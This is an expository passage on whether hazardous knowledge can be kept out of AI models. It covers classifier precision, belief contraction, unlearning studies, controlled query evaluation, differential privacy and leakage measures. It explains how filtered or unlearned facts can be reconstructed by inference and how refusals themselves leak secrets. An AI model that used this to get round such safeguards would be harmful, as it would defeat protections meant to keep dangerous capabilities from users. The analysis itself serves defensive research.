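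High precision is very hard to achieve when hazardous documents are rare. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 documents in a collection of one billion is hazardous, or 100,000 in total. A classifier that catches 95 percent of these and wrongly flags only 1 percent of the harmless documents would remove 95,000 hazardous documents and about 10 million harmless ones. Its recall would be 95 percent, but its precision would be 0.94 percent, meaning that more than 99 of every 100 documents removed would be harmless.

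For at least half of the removals to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag no more than about 1 harmless document in 10,500, instead of 1 in 100. A developer could run a second classifier on everything the first one flags. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, precision would rise to about 47 percent, but the number of missed documents would almost double, to 9,750. In practice, two classifiers tend to misclassify the same documents, so the gain would be smaller.

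The ten million wrongly removed documents probably won't be a random 1 percent of the collection, because a classifier for dangerous biology is more likely to flag a vaccine study than a recipe. A random loss of that size might hardly affect the model, but if the collection has 20 million documents about microbiology and nearly all the errors fall among them, the model loses about half of its training data in that field. The 5,000 missed documents may also matter disproportionately, because they can repeat facts from the 95,000 that the developer removed.

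### Whether the boundary can be exact

This arithmetic assumes that each document is either hazardous or not, and that somebody knows which. If two experts disagree about a tenth of the examples, the classifier learns from some disputed labels, and its measured recall depends on whose labels the tester uses.

Some researchers see this vagueness as a defect that more work would fix. Jassi Pannu, one of the scientists behind the data levels, says in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* that no expert-backed guidance tells developers which data poses meaningful risks, so some developers guess. Bloomfield and colleagues want rules that leave little room for local, subjective decisions, so that similar cases are treated alike and scientists spend less time arguing about which rules apply to them. They criticise older dual-use policies for asking scientists what was "reasonably anticipated"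 to result from an experiment. Yet their own definitions of BDL-1 to BDL-4 all begin with data "reasonably anticipated" to enable an AI system to learn something. They regard these definitions as a first draft, which the Board would replace with specific viral families, types of data and quantities.

The other view is that the concept itself is vague, so better drafting cannot make it exact. Whether information is hazardous depends on who has it, what else they know and what defences exist, and all of these change. The genetic sequence of an extinct virus became more dangerous once laboratories could build viruses from sequences. There is also no obvious point at which adding details to a general account of a method turns it into instructions. People may also respond to an exact limit by staying just inside it. If a rule restricted data on more than 1,000 variants of a virus, a laboratory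 could publish data on 999. Carter and Butchello accept that decisions about users will "ultimately depend on the good-faith judgments" of the people making them.

The second view is more convincing about the concept of hazardous information, but people can still write an exact rule. Traffic law has both an offence of dangerous driving, which a court has to interpret, and speed limits, which a camera can check. A speed limit is useful even though some people drive dangerously below it and a driver above it on an empty road may endanger nobody. Legislators can also change it when it works badly. Similarly, a developer can specify a particular classifier and a threshold of 0.8, and anyone with the data can check that no remaining document scores higher, although this doesn't establish that the remaining documents are harmless.

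## What can be inferred from what is left

After a developer removes every document that scores above the threshold, the model learns from the rest. Each remaining document may be harmless on its own, but someone who combines several of them may be able to work out what the removed ones contained.

### Two facts and a rule

Suppose a knowledge base contains a fact A, a fact B, and the rule "A and B imply S", where S is a hazardous statement. S is in the deductive closure even if nobody entered it as a fact, so it can still be derived after an engineer deletes S alone. To prevent this, the engineer has to delete at least one of A, B and the rule, and there is no logical reason to prefer one over another.

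In a realistic knowledge base, the same conclusion can be derived in several ways. Suppose this one also contains C and the rule "A and C imply S". If we delete B, S still follows from A and C. Deleting A blocks both derivations, but A may be a fact that doctors use every day.

If the engineer deletes B, a user who already knows it can also restore it by typing it into the prompt, and S follows again. The engineer therefore has to count what users already know from elsewhere, called auxiliary knowledge, as part of the base. Adding statements to a set never removes any of its consequences, a property logicians call monotony. A search tool or a pasted document can therefore only enlarge the closure.

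### Belief contraction

Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published an exact theory of this choice in 1985. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains, their AGM model represents someone's beliefs as a logically closed set K, which already contains everything that follows from it. Contraction removes a statement p and leaves a smaller set, K ÷ p. It has to satisfy six postulates:

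- Closure: the new set is also logically closed.
- Success: the new set does not imply p, unless p is a logical truth.
- Inclusion: contraction adds nothing.
- Vacuity: if K did not imply p in the first place, nothing changes.
- Extensionality: removing either of two logically equivalent statements gives the same result.
- Recovery: adding p back restores everything that was in K, or in symbols K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p.

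Contraction starts by listing the largest subsets of the original set that do not imply p. For the base with A, B and one rule, these are {A, B}, {A, rule} and {B, rule}. A selection function picks the subsets most worth keeping, and only the entries common to all the picked subsets remain. If it picks only {A, rule}, the engineer loses B. If it picks all three, the engineer loses everything, because no entry appears in all of them.

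Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson proved that, for closed sets, the contractions built in this way are exactly those that satisfy the six postulates. The postulates do not determine the selection function, so the choice between A, B and the rule has to be made on grounds other than logic. Gärdenfors suggested ranking statements partly by their explanatory power, which would usually mean keeping natural laws and giving up single facts. A developer would more likely rank them by how many legitimate uses they have.

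Philosophers have argued most about Recovery. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, someone reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then finds out that the book is a novel and gives up the belief that she had a child. Later the person learns from a reliable source that she had a child. Recovery would restore the beliefs that she had a son and that she had a daughter, although the new source didn't mention either.

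A developer who followed Recovery would have a similar problem. Suppose a system holds a working method for making a weapon, and the developer contracts by the statement "some method works". The details of the method must be removed, because they imply that statement. But Recovery requires the remaining set to keep the conditional "if some method works, this one does", because without it, adding the statement back could not restore the details. Anyone who told the system that somebody had succeeded could then get the method from it.

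The problem goes away if the contraction works on a belief base, a list of the statements that someone holds independently, instead of on its closure. If the list contains "Cleopatra had a son" and "Cleopatra had a daughter", giving up "Cleopatra had a child" deletes both, and adding that statement back later restores neither. For closed sets, the encyclopedia still describes finding a plausible contraction without Recovery as an open problem. One of the better attempts links unrelated beliefs, so a scholar who stops believing her car is parked outside might also have to stop believing that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*.

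Two bases can have the same closure, yet the same change can affect them differently. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, Abe believes that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and, separately, that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Bob believes that the party will support it and that Smith will vote for it if and only if the party does. They would answer every question about the subsidy the same way. But when both learn that the party won't support it, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it and Bob doesn't. An engineer therefore can't predict the effects of a deletion from a system's current answers alone. That also requires a list of what the system has stored, and nobody has such a list for a neural network.

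### Secrets assembled from public sources

People inferred secrets from public information long before language models could. In the spring of 1964, the US weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked young physicists with no weapons experience to design a nuclear weapon without access to secrets. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute, the conclusion of this Nth Country Experiment was that a government with limited resources could develop a "credible" weapon. The Nuclear Museum reports that when the physicists presented their work to people with security clearance, civilian officials were stunned but the scientists weren't surprised.

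Two critics at the laboratory were less convinced, because their own calculations, which used computer codes that the young physicists did not have, did not match the design. Censors have blacked out much of the critique, so outsiders can't tell how serious the disagreement was. Nobody built the device. The experiment is good evidence that capable people could get a long way using open sources, but weaker evidence that they could have produced a working weapon.

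In 1979 the US government went to court to stop *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, from publishing an article by Howard Morland on how the hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no access to classified documents and had pieced the article together from public material, interviews and visits. In March a federal judge blocked publication under the Atomic Energy Act, which covers such information regardless of who produces it. The government dropped the case in September after a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information by Charles Hansen, another amateur researcher, and the magazine then ran the article. Higher courts never decided whether the law can restrict an inference from public sources, but the case shows a practical weakness of trying to do so. If one person can draw the inference, others can too, and a court order against one of them doesn't stop the rest.

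US classification rules address this problem. Under Executive Order 13526, signed in 2009, officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals an association or relationship that meets the standards for classification and that the individual items do not already reveal. For example, a table of a crew's leave dates might reveal when their ship will sail, even if each sailor's dates are harmless on their own.

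Officials can make A and B from the knowledge base secret as a pair while leaving each one public. This rule restricts a government employee who holds the table, but not an outsider who collects the dates one by one. A filter that scores one training document at a time can't apply the rule if A and B are in different documents.

In these cases somebody in government already knew the secret. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, showed in 1986 that public texts can also imply something that nobody has noticed. One group of medical papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous and affects how blood vessels react. Another reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, a disorder of the circulation in the fingers and toes, tend to have viscous blood and vessels that constrict too readily. The two groups of researchers hardly cited each other. Swanson put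 their findings together and suggested that fish oil might help Raynaud's patients. This was only a hypothesis until doctors tested it in a small clinical trial in 1989, which found a benefit for some patients. No list of forbidden facts could have included Swanson's hypothesis, because nobody had stated it before he did.

### Facts that training texts only imply

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model could infer a censored fact from hints scattered across its training documents, using a harmless fact in place of a dangerous one. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements giving the distance and direction from a place called, for example, "City 50337" to various cities. The place was Paris, but no document named it, and every city in the comparisons was at least 2,000 kilometres away.

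When Treutlein and colleagues asked the models which cities the codes stood for, the models named the right one an average of 56 percent of the time across five cities. They could also often pick out a typical food of the place from a list that included foods from neighbouring countries. They did this without writing out any reasoning, so a monitor that reads a model's reasoning would have had nothing to check.

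The inference seems to have happened during training. When the researchers instead put up to 200 of the documents in the prompt and asked for an immediate answer, GPT-3.5 essentially failed.

Other tasks gave mixed results. Models that had seen only the inputs and outputs of a mathematical function could often write down the function if it was simple, such as adding 14, but struggled with more complicated ones. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both attempted. Treutlein and colleagues thought that the models of 2024 were unlikely to do this with hazardous information, which would require much more complex inferences. They also trained their models on documents made up entirely of clues, whereas real clues are scattered among irrelevant text. These are both good reasons not to treat the Paris result as a forecast. But GPT-4 is now far behind the best models, so the reassuring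 assessment of what models can do is also out of date.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) found that models can use facts from earlier training to make inferences about new examples. It also cites work by others in which models could describe a behaviour they had learned only from examples.

Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether unsafe capabilities can emerge in practice from the harmless data left after filtering. They report that filtering out whole scientific domains appears to give more durable protection than filtering out niche topics. This is what one would expect from the knowledge base, because removing a whole domain is likely to remove A and B along with S. But the filters in these studies also differed in other ways that might explain the result.

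### Deducing an unlearned fact

The same difficulty arises with unlearning after training. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that has unlearned that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. If the model still retains the facts that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross and that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross, anyone who extracts both can deduce the unlearned fact under the test's family rules. Wu and colleagues call a fact deeply unlearned only if it cannot be deduced from the facts that remain.

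The researchers invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, wrote 48 rules such as the one about husbands and fathers, and trained four models on the facts. They then tried to remove one relationship at a time, using four unlearning methods. Removing a relationship deeply could mean removing more than ten facts. For over half of the facts in the collection, their program found between 6 and 17 different minimal sets of facts that could be removed to achieve this.

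The best methods could make a model forget the target itself with little other damage, but none could remove at least 80 percent of a minimal set while keeping at least 80 percent of everything else. The best combination kept 77 percent, so removing one fact about one family did a lot of other damage.

Unlike inferences from a set of family rules, many inferences from real-world knowledge are only probable. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, made two models unlearn 200 facts each from a database of real-world knowledge. One was that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. After unlearning, the model's confidence in this fact was much lower, but it retained two related claims, that the firm is known for its connection with Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owns Brookfield Place. Another model, acting as a judge, guessed the missing fact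 from these two.

When Wei and colleagues counted inferences of this kind, the measured success of unlearning dropped by at least 20 percent for most combinations of model and method. Even facts the model held with low confidence helped the judge. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) extends such tests to six patterns of logical reasoning, including process of elimination.

An obvious response is to unlearn the supporting facts too. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, tried this with facts from the Harry Potter novels on two newer and larger models. They searched each model for chains of facts, such as Ron and Ginny Weasley's shared parents, that lead to a target fact. They then unlearned either every fact in those chains or only a minimum cut. Among the sets of facts whose removal breaks every chain, the minimum cut is the one in which the model has the lowest total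 confidence.

The table shows results for one unlearning method on Google's Gemma 4 31B. A score of 1 for broken chains means every tested route to the targets had lost at least one fact. The last column gives the share of questions about unrelated neighbouring facts that the model answered as it had before.

| What the researchers unlearned | Score for broken chains | Neighbouring answers unchanged |
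|---|---|---|
| Only the targets | 0.39 | 93% |
| Targets and all supporting facts found | 0.999 | 20% |
| Targets and the minimum cut | 0.58 | 84% |

The minimum cut did much less damage, but it left many chains usable. It also can't break a chain that nobody has found. The search found 1,376 valid chains on Gemma, while a separate search of a map of the novels' characters found 2,794. When Wang and colleagues raised the number of targets from 50 to 200 on the other model, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.73. A developer trying to remove a field of biology would have far more than 200 targets, and nobody has a complete map of which biological facts follow from which others.

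### Does exclusion weaken as reasoning improves?

These results suggest a general argument against relying on exclusion:

1. Much hazardous information follows from other information, or becomes likely given it.
2. Developers want to keep much of that other information, because it has legitimate uses.
3. A better reasoner can derive more from the same information.
4. AI systems are becoming better reasoners.

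If all four are true, a fixed exclusion rule protects less with each new generation of models, and a developer who wants the same protection has to exclude more each time.

The second premise is easy to accept because so much of biology and chemistry is dual-use. The third is close to true by definition, but it has a limit. The philosopher Isaac Levi pointed out that a logically closed set contains everything someone is committed to believing, which is far more than anyone works out. A weak model reaches only a small part of the closure of what it knows and a stronger one reaches more, but neither can get outside it by deduction alone. A model can go further by making a good guess, as the judge did with the architects, but the guess may be wrong.

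*Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes a way to measure how much removed knowledge a model can recover by reasoning. Researchers would make a model unlearn a known result and everything that leads to it, then ask it to derive the result again using only basic axioms and tools. A proof checker or a hidden set of software tests would judge the answer. Because deep unlearning works poorly, it would be hard to rule out that the model had remembered the result instead of deriving it. Models trained only on old texts, such as talkie, avoid part of this problem. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that telling a modern model to behave as if its knowledge ended earlier does not reliably remove what it learned later.

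The best evidence for the argument so far comes from cryptography. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that researchers had used a model to find a serious attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and a better attack on a reduced version of the AES cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography.

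According to the joint statement, the weaknesses "are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed". Nobody had published them, so a filter that looked for documents describing them would have found nothing to remove. The exception in the Success postulate helps explain why such information is hard to exclude. Contraction cannot remove a logical truth, and a mathematical theorem is almost as hard to remove because it follows from the axioms and is therefore in the closure of any base that contains them. A developer could still make a model worse at finding such weaknesses by removing large parts of mathematics from its training data, but few customers would want that model.

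Anthropic and OpenAI did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, so outsiders can't judge how much the models did without help or which parts of their training they relied on. But the two companies reached such results separately, which suggests that others could too. Both say they are strengthening the safeguards that prevent their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These safeguards restrict what the models will do, because there was no document containing the results that the companies could have removed from the training data.

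### What reasoning cannot supply

One objection is that cryptography is an unusually favourable case, because an attack on a cipher is a piece of mathematics that a computer can often test. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, observes that a complete attack such as the one on HAWK is extremely easy to check, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret keys. But the improved attack on AES is harder to verify, and even a machine-checked proof of such a result needs an expert to confirm that it proves the right statement.

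Biology offers far fewer shortcuts of this kind. Somebody has to measure how a particular mutation changes a virus. If the result does not follow from the training data, even a perfect reasoner could not deduce it, so the first premise of the argument is false for such facts. Someone who knew these facts would still need the tacit knowledge that the novices in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial lacked.

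The objection is strong, but it is less reassuring than it first appears. A model that can't deduce a measurement may still predict it, as some models do for viral reproduction. Such predictions could help a laboratory choose which few experiments to run. The trial may also understate how much newer models would help a novice. And once scientists publish a measurement, anyone can reason from it.

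Exclusion is therefore likely to work longest for experimental data that few people hold and that models can't predict from published work. The strictest Biosecurity Data Levels are meant to cover this kind of data. Exclusion is likely to fail soonest in mathematics and software, where a capable model can derive a result and test it entirely on a computer.

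## Keeping a secret while answering questions

Suppose the owner of the knowledge base with A, B and the rule "A and B imply S" doesn't want to delete anything, because trusted staff need all of it. Other users may also ask questions, and the owner wants to answer as many as possible without letting them work out S. Database researchers have studied this problem, called controlled query evaluation, since 1983. They can state an exclusion rule exactly in this setting because the data, the rule and the questions are all written in logic.

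### The policy and the censor

Cuenca Grau, Kharlamov and colleagues (2015), in *Controlled Query Evaluation for Datalog and OWL 2 Profile Ontologies (Extended Version)*, describe such a system in four parts:

- The dataset is a list of facts, here A and B. Users can't see it.
- The ontology is a set of general rules, here "A and B imply S". Users know it.
- The policy specifies what to protect, here S. Only administrators can see it.
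- The censor is a function that decides which true answers to release for each question.

The censor may withhold a true answer, but it never gives a false one. It preserves confidentiality if and only if S doesn't follow from the ontology combined with every answer the censor would give to every possible question. Because this test covers all possible questions, the guarantee holds however many a user asks.

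A censor that answers nothing would usually pass this test, so Cuenca Grau and colleagues look for an optimal censor. A censor is optimal if it preserves confidentiality and no other censor that preserves confidentiality releases everything it releases and more.

Suppose a user asks the toy base whether S is true, and the censor withholds the answer. The user then asks about A, which the censor can confirm because A does not imply S without B. When the user asks about B, the censor withholds the answer because confirming B would let the user derive S. A user who asked about B first would have learned B and got no answer about A. This base therefore has two optimal censors, one that releases A and one that releases B. As with belief contraction, there is no logical reason to prefer either.

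A censor that decides what to hide as questions arrive can reveal S if one user asks about A first, another asks about B first, and they share their answers. One person with two accounts could do the same. The owner can prevent this by choosing between A and B before anyone asks a question. *CQE in Description Logics Through Instance Indistinguishability (extended version)* (Cima, Lembo and colleagues, 2020) gives a procedure that goes through the facts in alphabetical order and keeps each one unless it would violate the policy together with those already kept. For the toy base, this keeps A and drops B for every user. A different order can produce the other optimal censor, so if doctors need B every day, the owner should put B first.

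A practical censor can either answer from an altered copy of the data, called a view, or leave the data unaltered and block any answer that matches a list of forbidden patterns, called an obstruction. In an example from Cuenca Grau and colleagues, a social network wants to hide who John's friends are. A view could replace Bob, his only friend in the data, with an anonymous placeholder. Users could then learn that John has a friend who likes the film *Seven*, but not who that friend is. This view is safe but not optimal, because it also hides the harmless fact that Bob likes *Seven*.

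A view resembles filtered training data, and an obstruction resembles a filter on a model's answers. Cuenca Grau and colleagues proved that some safe censors of each kind have no equivalent of the other kind.

### What a refusal gives away

Even if the released answers don't imply S, the refusals might reveal it. Suppose the censor confirms A, then replies that the answer about B is confidential. A user who knows the rule and suspects that S is the secret can infer that B is probably true, because otherwise there would be nothing to hide.

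A stricter criterion, indistinguishability, rules this out. It requires that for every base containing the secret, there is a base without it that would produce the same answers to every question. In the toy example, the censor should answer the question about B as if the base contained only A, reporting that B does not follow from the base. The user then can't tell whether the base contains A and B or just A, even if they know how the censor works. Noninterference, a similar property in computer security, requires that changing secret data never changes what an uncleared user sees.

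Cima and colleagues show that a censor can pass the first test and fail this one. A company wants to hide the fact that one of its suppliers works on both Project A and Project B. Its censor confirms that the supplier works on Project B and that somebody works on Project A, but it will not name anyone on Project A. By themselves, these answers don't imply that any supplier works on both. But if the censor hides a name only when the supplier works on both projects, a user who knows this can infer that one does, because the censor would have named anyone who worked on Project A alone.

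An owner who doesn't want to choose between A and B might release only the answers that every optimal censor would give. The table compares this approach with the two optimal censors for the toy base.

| Question | Censor that releases A | Censor that releases B | Answers that both would give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is A true? | Yes | No answer | No answer |
| Is B true? | No answer | Yes | No answer |
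| Is A or B true? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Are both true? | No answer | No answer | No answer |
| Is S true? | No answer | No answer | No answer |

The last column gives the secret away, even though it looks the most cautious. A base that held only A would confirm A, one that held only B would confirm B, and an empty one would not confirm "A or B", so only a base with both facts produces this pattern. *Controlled Query Evaluation through Epistemic Dependencies* (Cima, Lembo and colleagues, 2024) uses a case like this to show that the approach preserves confidentiality when users can ask only about facts joined by "and", but not when they can also use "or".

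They also give a remedy, in which the owner first finds the "and" statements that every optimal censor would release, then answers only what follows from them. The toy base has no such statements, so the system no longer confirms "A or B". The drawback is that users learn neither A nor B, although either alone would have been safe.

### When an optimal censor exists, and how hard it is to find

Whether an optimal censor is computable depends on how much the rules can express. Cuenca Grau and colleagues studied Datalog, whose rules have the form "if these facts hold, so does this one", and three profiles (restricted versions) of OWL 2, the standard language for web ontologies.

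For Datalog in general, an optimal view may not exist, because there can be an endless series of ever longer harmless questions, and no finite view can answer them all without revealing the secret. Cuenca Grau and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can decide in every case whether an optimal view exists. One always exists under certain restrictions on the form of the rules and policy, but the time needed to compute it can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. This result covers parts of the OWL 2 profiles RL and EL.

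The third profile, QL, is much easier. It always has exactly one optimal censor, which a program can compute in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size). Every QL rule has only one condition, and the policy can protect only a single kind of fact. Each fact therefore either leads to the secret by itself or doesn't, so the owner never has to choose between two facts. The toy example's rule, "A and B imply S", has two conditions, so it can't be written in QL.

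If a policy can forbid combinations of facts, there can again be several optimal censors to choose from, even with an ontology this simple. With 20 suppliers who each work on both projects, there are two ways to protect each one, and so 2²⁰, or about a million, optimal sets of answers. Cima and colleagues showed in 2020 that deciding whether every optimal censor would release a given answer is coNP-complete. Finding one optimal censor that withholds the answer is enough to show that not all of them release it, but confirming that they all do can take time that grows exponentially with the number of facts, using any known method. The 2020 paper also describes a more cautious censor that releases less than an optimal one but runs as fast as an ordinary database query. For each supplier, it would hide both projects and reveal only that the company is a supplier.

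The 2024 paper covers policies about what users know, which logicians call epistemic policies. Suppose a hospital wants to hide which patients it has admitted. A policy that protects the statement "some patient has been admitted" would have to hide that the hospital has any patients at all. An epistemic policy can instead require that a user who knows a particular patient was admitted also knows that the patient consented. Users can then learn that the hospital has patients, but not the name of any patient who hasn't consented. Finding the answers that every optimal censor would give is again coNP-complete in general, but it is as easy as an ordinary database query if the policy's rules don't form a cycle.

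All these languages limit what a rule can express. Full first-order logic allows "and", "or", "not", "every" and "some" in any combination, and Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed independently in 1936 that no algorithm can decide in every case whether one first-order statement follows from others. If S follows from the released answers, a program that searches for proofs will eventually find one. But the censor has to confirm that S does not follow before it answers, and when S does not follow, the search may never end. The censor could instead answer only if it finds a finite example in which all the released answers are true and S is false. Some harmless answers have no such example, so it would withhold more than necessary.

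### What the guarantee assumes

A proof that a censor preserves confidentiality depends on four assumptions:

- **The policy is complete.** If another hazardous statement, T, follows from A alone and the policy lists only S, the censor will release A and so reveal T.
- **The ontology is correct.** If A and C also imply S in reality, but nobody has written that rule down, the censor may release both. A user who knows the rule can then derive S.
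- **The query language is known.** As the table showed, a method that is safe for questions with "and" can fail when users can also ask questions with "or".
- **Auxiliary knowledge is known.** If the censor releases A to a user who already knows B, that user has S.

The first two are hard to meet for a subject such as biology, where researchers keep finding new connections. The third is a problem for chatbots, because people can ask them anything they can put into words. But the fourth may be the hardest, because no owner can find out what every user already knows. Releasing B instead of A would not help, since another user may already know A.

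### Why no useful database can ignore what people already know

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a goal that would make the fourth assumption unnecessary. It applied to statistical databases, such as a census, which are meant to reveal facts about groups while protecting individuals. Access to such a database should not let anyone learn something about an individual that they could not have learned without that access.

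*On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (Dwork and Naor, 2010) proves that no useful database can meet this goal when an attacker may have arbitrary outside knowledge. In its example, people's exact heights are secret, and a database gives the average height of women of each nationality. Someone already knows that Terry Gross, an American radio presenter, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. This clue reveals little by itself, but anyone who has it can look up the average and work out her height, even if she is not in the database.

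The proof shows how to construct such a clue for other databases. A useful database gives answers that users could not have predicted. Someone who knows the data can turn those answers into a random-looking string of bits, r, that is as long as the secret, y. They make the clue by comparing r with y, writing 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they match. For example, if y is 1011 and r is 0110, the clue is 1101. To somebody without the database, r could be almost anything, so the clue reveals almost nothing about y. A user of the database can compute r and compare it with the clue in the same way to recover y.

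Dwork and Naor compare the chance that someone with the clue and the database finds a secret with the chance that someone with only the clue does. In the simpler version of the theorem, the difference is at least

1 − (γ + μ + η + 2^−ℓ)

Here γ is the chance that the data contains no secret of the required length, μ is the chance of finding a secret from the database without the clue, η measures how far r is from perfectly random, and ℓ is the length of the secret in bits. If γ, μ and η are each 0.01 and ℓ is 20, the difference is about 0.97. To hide the secret, the theorem requires the database's answers to have a little over three bits of unpredictability for each bit of the secret. A second version covers databases that add random errors to their answers, provided the answers stay close to the truth.

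One objection is that whoever makes the clue in this proof already knows the secret and could just tell someone. Dwork and Naor call their attacker "arguably contrived" and don't conclude that people should give up on limiting disclosure. The theorem rules out a guarantee against all auxiliary knowledge, but it doesn't measure how often useful clues occur. They may be common for hazardous information, because nobody has to construct them. A scientist who knows all but one step of a procedure already has the clue, and can complete the procedure using any source that supplies the missing step.

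Encryption can meet a goal very similar to Dalenius's by making a message practically useless to an eavesdropper. *Differential Privacy*, an earlier paper by Dwork with the same impossibility result, explains that the recipient of an encrypted message has a key the eavesdropper lacks, whereas a database's legitimate user and its attacker may be the same person. A public chatbot has the same problem, because an answer that is clear to a student is also clear to an attacker.

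### Differential privacy protects people, not facts

Dwork and her colleague Frank McSherry replaced Dalenius's goal with a relative one, differential privacy. It doesn't promise that a database will reveal nothing harmful about someone. It limits how much difference their own record can make. A randomised method K for answering questions is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D₁ and D₂ that differ by one record, and any set R of possible results,

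Pr[K(D₁) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D₂) ∈ R]

With ε = 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so adding Terry Gross's record can make any result at most 10.5 percent more likely. Methods usually achieve this by adding random noise. If an insurer consults the database before deciding whether to cover her, her record will hardly affect the decision. The insurer may still learn something from the database that counts against her, but it would almost certainly have learned the same thing without her record. According to NIST, the US standards agency, large technology companies and the US Census Bureau have used differential privacy successfully.

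Differential privacy is designed to protect individuals while letting scientists discover general facts. In *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues (2021) give the example of research showing that smoking causes cancer. Anyone who knows this and learns that Mr S smokes can conclude that he has a higher risk of cancer. Bun and colleagues argue that this does not violate his privacy, even though it reveals something about him, because the research didn't depend on his records.

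Someone trying to exclude hazardous knowledge needs nearly the opposite. "This mutation helps the virus spread" is a general fact, like "smoking causes cancer". If hundreds of documents support it, removing any one of them makes little difference to the model, so a model can satisfy differential privacy and still learn the fact.

Google has trained a language model with a billion parameters in this way. *VaultGemma: A Differentially Private Gemma Model* (Sinha, Mesnard, McKenna and colleagues, 2025) reports a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 for each training sequence of 1,024 tokens, apart from a tiny allowance for failure. In their announcement, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that if information about a fact occurs in only one sequence, VaultGemma "essentially does not know that fact". The model can generally provide information that many sequences contain.

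This guarantee could protect a hazardous detail that appears in a single leaked document, but it applies equally to a vaccine result that appears only once. It also weakens quickly with repetition. If c records share a fact, the factor e^ε becomes e^(εc). Google's training mixture could include the same document up to seven times. With ε = 2 and seven copies, the factor is e^14, about 1.2 million, which is too large to offer practical protection.

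A developer could try to treat all the documents about a hazardous fact as one unit. To keep the combined factor at e for 10,000 sequences, ε would have to be 0.0001 for each one. This would require far more noise than VaultGemma used, and that amount already hurt performance. VaultGemma scored 11 percent on a trivia test, compared with 40 percent for a similar-sized Gemma model trained without differential privacy. Across several tests, it performed about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. The developer would also have to identify all 10,000 sequences, and removing them would then be simpler.

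VaultGemma's developers also tested it on about a million samples of training text and found no sign that it had memorised any. Diwan, Wang and Alabi reply in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* that the test probably missed the sequences a model is most likely to memorise. They still accept that the result is consistent with the mathematical guarantee.

### Measuring a partial leak

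Another weakness of the censors described earlier is that they check only whether S follows from the released answers, not whether those answers make S likely. A censor can release A even if A alone makes S 90 percent likely.

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, propose a measure for language models that counts partial leaks. It doesn't depend on whether any single reply is forbidden. It starts with a question whose answer should stay secret and compares how strongly someone believes the correct answer before and after using the model:

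impermissible information leakage = p(after) × log[p(after) / p(before)]

The table gives three examples, using natural logarithms.

| Belief before | Belief after | Log of the ratio | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.98 |
| 0.001 | 0.009 | 2.20 | 0.0198 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.095 | 0.094 |

In each of the first two rows, belief in the correct answer becomes nine times as strong, so the logarithm is the same. But the first person is now fairly sure of the answer, while the second still thinks it is very unlikely. Multiplying by the final belief makes the first leak 100 times as large as the second.

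The third row shows why small leaks matter. Suppose a project has 20 steps, and someone has a 90 percent chance of getting each one right, independently of the others. Their chance of getting all 20 right is about 12 percent. If the model raises the chance for each step to 99 percent, each answer leaks only 0.094, but the chance of getting all 20 right rises to 82 percent.

Glukhov and colleagues therefore define a guarantee that covers a series of answers. The developer sets a limit on the expected leakage, and the system has to stay below it for any choice of a given number of questions and for every set of initial beliefs the developer has decided to consider. The guarantee again depends on the assumption about auxiliary knowledge, because it doesn't cover an attacker who knows something the developer didn't consider.

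Limiting the leakage from each answer is easier, but the total can build up. If each answer leaks at most 0.02, then 100 answers may leak a total of 2, slightly more than in the first row of the table. The total can be even higher if the answers depend on one another in certain ways.

A developer can satisfy the limit by returning the model's answer only some of the time and an empty reply otherwise. The probability of a real answer is the limit divided by the worst-case leakage, capped at 1. For example, if the limit is 0.1 and the worst-case leakage is 2, users get an answer 5 percent of the time. Glukhov and colleagues proved that the model's expected usefulness is multiplied by the same probability, so here it falls to 5 percent of its original value wherever the developer applies the method.

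A cleverer method might do better, but they also proved an upper bound, for every method that meets the limit, on how useful the model can be to honest users who want to learn something from it. The bound depends on how closely these users' questions resemble an attacker's. The model can be very useful to an honest user only if what they want to know differs enough from what the attacker wants to know, or if its answers make an attacker more confident of something harmless.

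Glukhov and colleagues conclude that proper defences will inevitably make models less useful to honest users. The theorem supports this most strongly where honest and harmful questions overlap, as in the orthopoxvirus application, where the same knowledge could help weaken a virus or strengthen it. The theorem barely restricts answers about Everest. For a real model, nobody can calculate the bound exactly, because that would require knowing the initial beliefs of every relevant attacker and the worst-case leakage over every question they might ask.

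## Never learned: filtering the training data

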